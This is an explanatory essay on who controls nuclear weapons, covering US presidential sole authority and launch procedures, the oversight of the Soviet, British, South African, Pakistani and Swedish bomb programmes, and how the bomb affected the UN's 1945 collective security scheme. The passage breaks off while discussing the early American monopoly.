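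## Who can order nuclear weapons used, and who can refuse?

In the United States only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody has the right to veto the order. This rule, called sole authority, began as a way of keeping generals from using the bomb. People now defend it mostly because it lets a President respond to an attack within minutes. Military officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but very few would know enough to recognise one in time.

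### How the decision became the President's

The order of 25 July 1945 to attack Hiroshima also told the air force to drop further bombs as they became ready, so nobody had to ask Truman again before bombing Nagasaki. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein, 2018) reproduces General Marshall's handwritten reply on the memo that the bomb must not be released "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

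Marshall's note covered only one bomb in one war. Early in 1946, General Hoyt Vandenberg wrote in a plan for an atomic striking force that the orders would come from a very high level, "probably" the President. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, asked for a formal answer and mentioned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might act on their own initiative. *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, from The President and the Bomb, quotes a State Department official who found it hard to see who could hold the authority except the President, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs together.

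The National Security Council settled the matter that September in a paper called NSC-30, which left the decision to the Chief Executive "when he considers such decision to be required" and set no conditions on his choice. The paper also advised against public discussion of whether to use the bomb, since this might put a moral question before Americans too early and encourage the Soviet Union. It said that if the American people were to decide, they should do so in an actual emergency, but a government has no time to consult the public then.

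No law had given Truman this power. In November 1950 his press office claimed that "by law" only the President could authorise the use of the bomb, but according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, this was wrong. The Atomic Energy Act let the President transfer weapons to the armed forces but did not mention who could order their use. The Congressional Research Service now describes the authority as inherent in the President's constitutional role as commander-in-chief, while Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also points to statutes. The source of the authority matters because Congress can amend a statute or override a policy paper but cannot override the Constitution.

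Truman also refused to share the decision with allies. Britain had lost its wartime veto. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee came to Washington in December 1950 to ask for a promise of consultation, Truman would put in writing only that he wanted to keep Attlee informed. Eisenhower later agreed with Britain on procedures for reaching a joint decision, but these depended on the circumstances at the time.

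### From civilian vaults to military bases

At first Truman could control the bomb by keeping it from the military. The weapons had no locks, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held them. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the military custody of them. Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. At a meeting six days later, he told officials that the bomb was not a military weapon because it wiped out "women and children and unarmed people".

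The military got its first nine complete weapons in 1951 and moved them to Guam. Truman transferred no more, although in September 1952 he approved a plan for the Defense Department to hold weapons overseas and some at home. Under Eisenhower, weapons moved from civilian to military custody, and by January 1961 the armed forces held about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000.

Some of this resulted from weapon design. In early bombs the fissile core was a separate part, so the Commission could keep the core while the Air Force kept the rest. Newer weapons had the core sealed inside. Military planners also wanted to be ready for war within hours, whereas in the late 1940s they had assumed that mobilising would take more than a month. By the end of the 1950s the President still had the sole right to order an attack, but thousands of other people had physical possession of the weapons.

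### Eisenhower's advance orders

Eisenhower went further and, before any war had started, gave some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons, which historians call predelegation. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history and critique of sole authority, he did this because the United States had almost no early warning and no reliable way to get an order from the President to the forces. A Soviet attack on Washington might have left nobody able to order a reply.

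In April 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air defence units to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and spent two years going over the detailed instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published these instructions after an eight-year effort to have them released. They applied to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others. A commander could act only if there had been a major attack on the United States or on large American forces and he could not reach the President in time, and his authority lapsed once he could reach him.

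The instructions also covered non-nuclear attacks. Burr notes that if Soviet tanks had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking anyone. Eisenhower was uneasy about this. He said that extending the authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", and he tightened the wording of the instructions several times. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them and certify that they had shown them to nobody else. The first published reference to the instructions appeared in the early 1980s.

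In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a field commander who could not reach the White House during a large Soviet military move "could start the thermonuclear holocaust" on his own. Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this. Under Lyndon Johnson, officials found that the standing orders called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, whether or not China had taken part. Johnson changed the orders in October 1968.

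Knight-Boyle writes that the last formal delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons, to the head of North American air defence, ended in 1992. But *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cites unnamed sources who said parts of the system still existed. The records that would settle this are still secret.

### How an order would travel today

Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, has published a timeline for a long-range attack, counted from the moment the enemy missiles leave the ground. Combined with Knight-Boyle's account, it runs roughly as follows:

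1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska judge whether the attack is real, and ground radars can confirm it after about ten minutes.
2. Officers connect the President to an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes the options in a book of prepared war plans. A military aide carries the book in a briefcase called the "football".
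3. The President decides, between about minute 10 and minute 17. He may ask for advice, but he does not have to take it or wait for it.
4. The Pentagon's command centre asks him for a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only proves who he is.
5. By minute 20 the command centre has sent the launch order, a coded message of about 150 characters, directly to the crews. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.
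6. The crews compare part of the message with sealed codes in their safes, and launch. Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can call them back.

By most estimates, the President has less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, estimates six minutes or less in some situations, after a briefing that might last 30 seconds. Blair, a former missile launch officer, argues that the procedure pushes a President towards firing before incoming warheads land, because the land-based missiles and the command network might not survive. Warning systems have produced false alarms, so this pressure is dangerous even with a sensible President.

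If a President wanted to use nuclear weapons first, the same steps would apply without the deadline. The officers at the command centre could ask questions and bring in advisers, and retired General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that they would. The Secretary of Defense does not have to confirm the order, although many people believe he does.

### What locks and second officers can stop

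In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, with little more than a young American sentry to prevent a pilot from taking off. The committee wanted better protection, and engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory had a device that could provide it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these devices, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

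A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It keeps the arming circuit open, so the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion until someone enters the right code. Later versions shut down after several wrong codes, and designers buried the lock deep enough that a thief would probably ruin the weapon by trying to bypass it. Some commanders disliked the locks because a lost code could leave them with useless weapons in a war. The Navy held out longest. A submarine crew that had lost contact with Washington could physically fire its missiles until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting a coded device to submarine missiles.

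The two-person rule addresses the same danger by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to complete a launch alone. In the missile bunker that the National Park Service preserves in South Dakota, two officers shared a red safe holding two keys, and each had to turn one. Today five crews of two control each squadron of 50 missiles, and firing them takes launch "votes" from two crews, so a single rebellious crew cannot fire them on its own.

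These precautions are very good at stopping a thief, a rogue pilot or an insane crew, but they do nothing to stop an insane President, because his order comes with the codes that open the locks. The voting system also makes it harder for crews to prevent a launch by refusing. Knight-Boyle notes that if three of the five crews refused, the other two could still launch all 50 missiles.

### Other nuclear states

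Other governments have made different choices, at least on paper.

| Country | Who can authorise use | Other people involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | The Prime Minister | Submarine officers must verify and carry out the order, but need no unlocking code from London |
| France | The President | The chief of the defence staff passes on the order |
| Russia | The President | The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have briefcases of their own; whether either could block an order is unclear |
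| China | The top party leadership, through the Central Military Commission | The commission is a collective body, but Xi Jinping chairs it and its procedures are secret |
| India | A political council chaired by the Prime Minister | A second council, chaired by the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its decisions |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the Prime Minister | Ministers and senior officers sit on it together |

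Britain trusts its officers most. Each new Prime Minister writes the submarine commanders a letter, kept in a safe on board, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. This delegates authority in advance, although the commander does not see the instructions until he needs them. At the opposite extreme, a 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command but calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers his control of the forces.

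The committees in China, India and Pakistan show that a nuclear state does not have to give the decision to one person. They are weaker evidence that a committee would restrain its chairman, since he usually has power over the other members' careers. In Pakistan, the army's influence also matters more than who formally sits on the committee. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 created a commander of strategic forces, whom the Prime Minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

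None of the six gives its legislature a vote on a launch.

### Dahl and Scarry

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had handed decisions about these weapons to a small group of experts and officials without really choosing to. He called this guardianship, after Plato's idea that the wise should rule because most people lack the knowledge to govern well. Nuclear strategy looks like the strongest case for guardianship because it is technical, secret and deadly.

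Dahl argued that governing takes moral judgement as well as technical skill, and that experts have no special claim to moral judgement. Physicists can calculate how many people a warhead would kill, but they cannot use physics to determine what would justify killing them. Technical knowledge is also less certain than it seems, because no two nuclear-armed powers have fought a nuclear war. A strategist's belief about how Moscow would respond to a limited strike is therefore partly a guess. Dahl accepted that the public did not understand the subject. He wanted citizens to become better informed, and suggested that randomly chosen groups of them could study such questions with expert help.

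His argument doesn't help a President decide what to do at minute 12 of an attack, when no citizens' panel could meet. It applies better to the choices officials make years earlier, such as whether to threaten first use, which cities to put in the war plans and whether to keep missiles that would be destroyed unless launched quickly.

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy because they remove the people's consent to war. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so a President must make his case in public to people who can reject it. A large conventional war also needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers, who can desert, protest or refuse to enlist. Scarry thought the constitutional right to bear arms served the same purpose by spreading military power through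 the population. In her view, a President with nuclear weapons needs neither a vote nor an army, so he has the power of a king over everyone his missiles can reach. She concluded that the only remedy was to get rid of the weapons.

Scarry's argument about Congress is her most convincing. Congress has not declared war since 1942. But Truman sent troops to Korea without a declaration, and later Presidents fought other conventional wars without one, so nuclear weapons cannot be the whole explanation. Scarry believed that living with nuclear weapons had accustomed Congress to deferring to Presidents more generally, which is plausible but hard to prove. Her reading of the right to bear arms is more eccentric, and the Supreme Court has treated that right mainly as an individual right to self-defence.

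### Speed, elections and the duty to refuse

Defenders of sole authority reply that deterrence depends on speed. If an enemy thought a surprise attack could destroy American forces while a committee argued, it might be tempted to launch one. According to the Congressional Research Service, even most critics accept that the President could not consult Congress with missiles already in the air.

This is a good argument for letting one person order retaliation, but not necessarily for rushing, because missile submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could fire days later. Supporters of prompt launch answer that the President can always choose to wait, and that having both options makes an enemy more cautious. The argument from speed is much weaker for first use, because the United States would usually have hours or weeks to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Blair's hardest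 counterexample is an apparently certain and imminent strike by a country such as North Korea, when asking Congress might take too long.

Another reply is that voters choose the President and can hold him responsible in a way they cannot with a general. A 2026 War on the Rocks article adds that Congress can impeach him and that the Vice President and cabinet can remove his powers under the Twenty-fifth Amendment. Election does give him a better claim to this authority than anyone else in the chain of command, although people in the countries he might target have no vote. But impeachment takes weeks, and even the amendment requires a majority of the cabinet to agree, while a missile strike takes minutes.

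American military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Under the law of war, an attack must be necessary, distinguish soldiers from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he found it implausible that senior officers would carry out a plainly illegal order. He said that if a President called without an obvious reason, he would raise his hand "and not say 'no'" but ask for more information.

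Blair thought the duty to refuse an illegal order was a weak safeguard. The order normally goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, and Strategic Command would probably be too late to cancel it. Military lawyers have already approved the prepared plans, so an officer would be objecting to a plan his own side had certified. The duty also doesn't cover an order that is legal but terrible. The crews underground would not know why the order had been given and would assume that somebody above them had checked it. The duty to refuse therefore rests on a handful of people in a command centre, whom military culture has trained throughout their careers to obey civilian leaders.

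Officials have sometimes improvised checks on a president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind, told officers to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers in the nuclear command system to call him if Donald Trump ordered a launch. Milley later told Congress that he belonged to the chain of communication, not the chain of command. Neither man could lawfully have stopped the President. Their precautions may have been wise, but relying on generals to decide which elected leaders to obey undermines civilian control of the military.

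### Attempts to change the rule

The best-known proposal, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would forbid the President to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised such use. He could still answer a nuclear attack. They reintroduced the bill as the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025. The Congressional Research Service lists three other proposals: a Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, a bill to make no first use national policy, and one that would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress, but not to get its approval, before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

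The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman have suggested a smaller change. For first use, the Secretary of Defense would confirm that the order came from the President, and the Attorney General would certify that it was legal. This would be quicker than a vote in Congress and protect against a forged order. But the President appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so they would not be independent. Blair thinks Congress has considerable standing to prohibit first use, but is less sure that it can rearrange the chain of command.

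In a 2023 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, 61 per cent of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the President having sole authority over nuclear launches. Some of them could still prefer the President to Congress or the generals.

The rule did not change in 2025 or 2026. The Defense Department had reaffirmed it in a report to Congress in November 2024, and War on the Rocks still described it as American policy in 2026. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a programme to replace many of the warning and communication systems that serve the President, which number about 250 by some estimates. Knight-Boyle warns that the new equipment will be more vulnerable to cyberattack than the old, which was largely safe because it was not connected to the internet.

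In October 2025 an American diplomat told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States would keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's nuclear decisions. *Nuclear command and control*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that Congress has enacted the same language. This commitment rules out handing the decision to a machine but does not require a second person to agree to it.

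## Did other countries' nuclear programmes have more oversight?

Most had less. The Soviet Union, Britain, South Africa and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons, and no one outside a small official circle in any of these countries reviewed the decision before the government made it. Sweden's parties, newspapers and parliament, by contrast, argued about a bomb for about a decade, and Sweden never built one.

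The table applies the four tests to whichever body in each country came closest to reviewing the programme.

| Country | Reviewing body | Informed? | Independent? | Could it say no? | Did it answer to those affected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | Special Committee, under Stalin | Yes | No, it ran the programme | Only Stalin could | No |
| Britain | Parliament | Barely | Partly, since the governing party had a majority | In law, but it could not see the spending | To British voters, who knew as little as it did |
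| South Africa | A few ministers | Yes | No | The head of government could | No, and most South Africans could not vote |
| Pakistan | A board of officials, later the army | Partly | No | In theory | No |
| Sweden | Parliament and the governing party | Largely | Yes | Yes, and it refused money in 1958 | To Swedish voters |

### Stalin's Special Committee

The Soviet atomic research effort was small during the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a national priority. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the wartime cabinet he chaired, put all work on the bomb under a Special Committee of nine. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, chaired the new committee. Two members were physicists, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, and the rest were party leaders, industrial managers and police officials.

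Under the decree, nobody could interfere in the programme or demand information about it without special permission from Stalin's cabinet, whereas in the United States Stimson had to persuade congressmen not to ask questions. Soviet funding appeared in the state budget as "Special Expenditures", much as the American funding had appeared under "Expediting Production".

Beria's Special Committee supervised the work closely. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, records more than 140 meetings in nearly eight years, and the heads of the weapons laboratory at Sarov had to report every month. Sarov itself disappeared from Soviet maps, and official papers called the bomb a "jet engine". A Technical Council examined the scientific plans, but five of its eleven members also sat on the Special Committee.

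Even Kapitsa, who did object, argued about how to build the bomb rather than whether to build it. In November 1945 he complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score, and that Soviet scientists should find their own cheaper route instead of copying the Americans. Stalin let him leave the project, and Kapitsa lost his institute the following year.

The committee did not keep the rest of the leadership informed either. Party leaders arrested Beria in June 1953 and abolished his committee the same day. At a party meeting in July, they complained that he had arranged the first hydrogen bomb test without telling them.

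### What the spies contributed

The August 1945 decree also put Beria in charge of foreign intelligence on the bomb, so he controlled the stolen secrets and the scientists who used them. His most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team. In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Beria therefore probably knew more about the bomb's design than the seven members of Congress who had approved its funding.

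Estimates of the time this saved are fairly similar. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of November 1950, says that Gordon Dean, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The historian David Holloway says in an account published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) that stolen secrets as a whole saved months or even years. Kurchatov wrote at the time that the secrets let his team bypass many very laborious stages of the work.

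The leaders of the Soviet project decided in 1946 to copy the American designs as closely as possible. Their scientists could not simply trust the documents describing those designs, because they might have been wrong or planted. Goncharov and colleagues report that the scientists repeated the full cycle of experiments and calculations before testing a bomb. The government had wanted a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. The test took place on 29 August 1949, about 20 months late.

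Even with stolen designs, the Soviets still needed fissile material, and they were short of uranium. By their own account, the ore they seized in central Europe around the end of the war saved them at least a year. It may have helped them as much as everything Fuchs told them. Without either, the American monopoly would probably have lasted into the early 1950s.

### Attlee's committee of six

British scientists had helped build the American bomb, but the 1946 American law cut them off from further work on it. Prime Minister Clement Attlee handled atomic questions in small committees of ministers. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the finance minister, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, told one of these committees that Britain could not afford an enrichment plant. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin arrived late and disagreed. One official recalled him saying that Britain had to have "this thing"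 whatever it cost, with a "bloody Union Jack" on top of it.

On 8 January 1947 Attlee asked a new committee, GEN 163, to decide whether Britain should build a bomb. The committee met only once, and its six members included Bevin but not Dalton or Cripps. Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and that other countries might well develop the weapon too. The ministers agreed to go ahead, with special arrangements to keep the work secret, and did not tell the full cabinet. Attlee later explained that NATO did not yet exist, that the Americans might have withdrawn from Europe, and that he had not trusted some of his colleagues with such secrets.

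Parliament learned about it 16 months later, on 12 May 1948. According to Hansard (1948), the official record of debates, George Jeger, a Labour member, asked whether Britain was making adequate progress with modern weapons. The Minister of Defence, A. V. Alexander, replied that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed." When Jeger asked for more detail, Alexander said that giving it would not be in the public interest. By most accounts, the government had arranged the question so that it could make the announcement without a debate.

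Emrys Hughes, a Labour member who opposed the bomb, kept asking about it. In July 1949 he asked how much more the government meant to spend on it, and Alexander sent him a copy of the 1948 answer (Hansard, 1949). That December another minister refused to tell him whether Britain could make a bomb (Hansard, 1949). Britain tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Three weeks later Hughes pointed out that the government had spent well over £100 million without Parliament knowing. Winston Churchill, who had criticised the previous government and was now Prime Minister again, replied that he was content to follow its precedent (Hansard, 1952).

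Later governments followed it too. In the 1970s, governments of both parties paid for Chevaline, a secret improvement to Britain's submarine missiles. Parliament heard about it only in January 1980, when it had cost about £1 billion.

Attlee's reasons for wanting a British bomb were respectable, and Parliament would probably have accepted them, since the Conservatives were unlikely to oppose it. That makes the secrecy harder to defend. A debate on whether to build the weapon, with no technical details, would have caused the government little trouble except with its own left wing.

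### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's government told parliament about its nuclear weapons only after dismantling them. Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, supposedly for peaceful purposes such as excavation. The first device was ready in 1979, and by the end of the 1980s the country had six, all enriched-uranium devices with the same basic design as the Hiroshima bomb. The head of government controlled the programme directly, and only a few ministers knew about it.

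If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, South Africa's government planned to use its six bombs to seek Western intervention rather than to win a war. It would first hint that it had the weapons, then reveal them privately to the United States and other Western powers before telling the South African public, and finally test one.

F. W. de Klerk became President in September 1989 and soon ordered the bombs destroyed. He appointed Wynand Mouton, a retired university head, to audit the dismantling, which seems to have been the first time anyone outside the programme had a formal role in checking it. The work was finished by mid-1991, when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk told parliament about the programme on 24 March 1993. By then his officials had destroyed most of its records, so the public could learn little about how earlier leaders had made their decisions.

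De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose because the war in Angola was over, Cuban troops were leaving and the Cold War was ending. Many critics suspect that he did not want a black majority government to inherit them. Both explanations may be right. De Klerk answered to almost nobody, so he could give up the weapons as easily as his predecessors had acquired them. A parliament with real power over the programme might have stopped Vorster from pursuing the weapons, but it might also have delayed their dismantling under de Klerk.

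### The laboratory of A. Q. Khan

Pakistan's failure of oversight did the most harm abroad. In the early 1970s, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took designs for its centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes in uranium gas, back to Pakistan. In 1976 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, outside the control of the country's atomic energy commission.

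Khan controlled his own budget and dealt with foreign suppliers as he saw fit, although a board of three senior officials nominally supervised him. Export controls forced him to buy most of his equipment through front companies and middlemen, so ordinary auditing would have been awkward for the government as well as for him. The security staff concentrated on keeping spies and attackers out, and were poorly placed to ask what Khan was sending abroad.

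From about 1987 Khan's network began using the same suppliers and routes to sell nuclear technology abroad. It sold centrifuge technology to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya, and also supplied Libya with plans for a bomb. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

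The Pakistani government said that Khan had acted without its knowledge. Khan later said that it had known, and many analysts doubt that he could have moved so much equipment without help from some army officers. His supervisors were either badly informed, if he acted alone, or not independent, if officers helped him. Civilian politicians could not find out which, because the army had largely excluded them. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, said that when she was Prime Minister in 1989 she learned more about the bomb from an American intelligence briefing than from her own generals.

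### Sweden's long argument

Sweden's programme started much like the others. A military research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, working largely from the Smyth Report, under the cover of civil defence research. In 1948 the institute planned a plutonium bomb. The plan's first outside critics were the partly state-owned atomic energy company and an official committee of experts, which objected that it would use up uranium needed for civilian research. Both were defending their own interests, but they knew enough about the subject to challenge the plan.

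Sweden's argument over nuclear weapons became public in 1954, when the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, called for the country to acquire them. He had a serious case, since Sweden belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union. Herbert Tingsten, editor of the country's leading liberal newspaper, agreed with him. Prime Minister Tage Erlander also leaned towards acquiring the bomb, but his Social Democratic party was badly split, and its women's federation declared its opposition in 1956. In February 1958, opponents gave Erlander a petition with 95,000 signatures.

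That year Swedlund asked for money to design nuclear explosives, against the advice of the defence minister, who warned him that he would not get it. The government refused and instead proposed research on protection against nuclear attack, which parliament approved. The protection programme cost about three quarters as much and included much of the same work, so parliament was still funding a good deal of bomb research. In 1959 a party working group whose secretary was Olof Palme, a future Prime Minister, recommended keeping Sweden's "freedom of action" by continuing the research and postponing the decision.

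Some later accounts claim that by 1965 Sweden was about six months from having a weapon. This is hard to believe, because the only plutonium Sweden ever had was about 100 grams that Britain supplied for research, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 60 times as much. Sweden dropped the weapons option in 1966, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the last of the work in 1972.

Public argument was only one reason Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme. The United States refused to sell Sweden nuclear weapons or help it make them, but offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully. The military therefore needed a plutonium reactor of its own, and the estimated cost rose sharply. Many Swedish officials also came to expect American protection if the Soviets attacked. Negotiations on the treaty then gave Sweden a diplomatic reason to stop.

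The debate's main effect was probably to delay the decision until these other reasons had built up. In 1957 the supreme commander, the Prime Minister and apparently most voters favoured a bomb. A committee of six ministers meeting in private that year could easily have approved one.

### Why regime type explains so little

Four countries with different kinds of government kept the decision to build a bomb from the public: Britain, a democracy; the Soviet Union, a dictatorship; South Africa, whose elections excluded most of its people; and Pakistan, which alternated between elected and military governments. The kind of government made more difference to how critics were treated afterwards. In Britain, Emrys Hughes could embarrass ministers for years and keep his seat, while in the Soviet Union Kapitsa lost his institute for writing a private letter.

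The other four governments hid a decision they had already made to build a bomb. Sweden had not made that decision. Its leaders were divided, and a public argument gave them an excuse to wait, so openness may have been partly a result of Sweden's hesitation rather than its cause. Sweden was also not at war and had no wartime partnership with the United States whose secrets it had to protect.

Scholars have paid far more attention to international controls than to these domestic arrangements. Born, a specialist in the oversight of armed forces, asks whether global governance of nuclear weapons can work unless democratic governance at home comes first. The question matters because weak supervision in one country allowed Khan to sell the technology to three others.

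### When political interference does harm

The political scientist Jacques Hymans studied whether control from above makes a programme work better or worse. His *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) examines 17 projects whose governments had firmly decided to get the bomb, which excludes Sweden. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, after an average of about 17 years, and Iran's was unresolved. South Africa took five years and Pakistan took 18.

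This is the opposite of what one would expect, since the science became public and the equipment easier to buy. Hymans attributes it to management, arguing that bomb projects go well when leaders provide money and let scientists and engineers run their own work, and badly when leaders impose technical decisions, promote flatterers and set colleagues against each other. Leaders can interfere in these ways most easily in states with weak institutions, where a ruler's personal wishes count for more than official rules. Hymans (2013) gives Libya as an example in a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. Libya bought a complete centrifuge plant from Khan, and when inspectors came to remove it, much of the equipment was still in its packing crates.

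The Soviet case is awkward for this theory because Stalin's government, which was not known for respecting professional independence, built a bomb in four years. Hymans answers that even there the nuclear scientists had considerable control over their work. Several critics discussed this in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). Matthew Fuhrmann accepted that autonomy helps but doubted that strong state institutions always produce it, since the Soviet Union and China both managed without them. He also thought Hymans had been too quick to dismiss the importance of how badly leaders wanted the bomb.

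Gaurav Kampani's objection, in the same discussion, matters more for oversight. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans blames the regime's bullying, but Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein mostly left his scientists alone until 1987 and they still made little progress. Their own chief had compartmentalised their work and chosen a poor technical method. His explanation is that politicians cannot judge experts' claims by themselves, and that secret programmes escape the institutions that would normally check those claims for them. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies rather than fixed outcomes.

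The Argentine case supports both Kampani's point and Hymans's. President Juan Perón backed Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, who built a secret laboratory on an island and announced that he had achieved controlled fusion, but had misread his experiment. Perón had interfered by choosing a favourite, and had also excluded the Argentine physicists who could have told him the claim was wrong.

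Hymans measures success by whether a country gets its bomb, and a parliament might reasonably prefer that it did not. His evidence supports keeping politicians out of technical decisions, such as the choice of centrifuge, but it is no argument against letting a parliament refuse a bomb. Scientists also need outsiders who can test their results, and Khan's career suggests that someone other than a laboratory's director should check its accounts and exports. Swedish politicians left the physics to the physicists and kept the decision on whether to build a weapon, although they should have looked more closely at what the protection research included.

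## How did the bomb change the collective security system designed in 1945?

The bomb put its owners beyond the reach of the military force that the UN Charter's enforcement scheme relied on. By the mid-1950s many countries relied for their safety on deterrence and on alliances led by the United States or the Soviet Union, rather than on the Security Council. But the scheme was already failing in 1947, when only one country had the bomb, because the great powers could not agree on how to supply it with troops.

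### Troops that never came

The UN Charter assumed that the great powers would stay united enough to make an aggressor back down. John Foster Dulles, who advised the American delegation in San Francisco and later became Secretary of State, thought the bomb had ruined this plan. In a 1953 speech quoted by Responsible Statecraft (2020), he said that none of the delegation had known about the bomb. He called the document a "pre-atomic-age charter" and said it was obsolete before it took effect.

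Enforcement actually broke down over something more ordinary. In February 1946 the Security Council asked its Military Staff Committee, which represented the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, to work out how countries would supply forces under Article 43. The committee reported in April 1947, and the Council spent that June and July on the report. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of how the Council has applied the article, shows where the talks stuck:

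- The United States, Britain, France and China wanted the five to make "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely in their mix of land, sea and air forces.
- The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute the same strength and the same mix, unless the Council made an exception.

The Soviet Union had a huge army but no strategic air force or ocean-going navy. Under the first formula, the Americans would have supplied most of the bombers and warships. Under the second, no country could have supplied many more than the Soviets could. The two sides also disagreed about how soon the troops should go home after an operation. Geib, who studied the dispute, sees national sovereignty as central to both governments' attitudes.

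The Council last discussed the report on 15 July 1947, two years before the first Soviet nuclear test. No country has signed an agreement to supply troops under Article 43, and the Council dropped the subject from its list of pending business in 1997, according to the United Nations. The Military Staff Committee kept meeting regularly with almost nothing to do. In 1994 Australia complained that the committee's annual statement on its work was identical to the previous year's.

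The Council has still occasionally approved the use of force. In 1950 it recommended that members help South Korea against the North, which it could do only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In 1990 it authorised members to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Neither North Korea nor Iraq had nuclear weapons at the time. In both cases the United States commanded the forces, and countries chose whether to contribute.

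### What the American monopoly was worth

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States might have enforced the peace by itself, or at least on its own terms. It had less to do this with than most people supposed. The Department of Energy released the figures in 1993: 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. (Some other counts for 1946 are slightly lower.)

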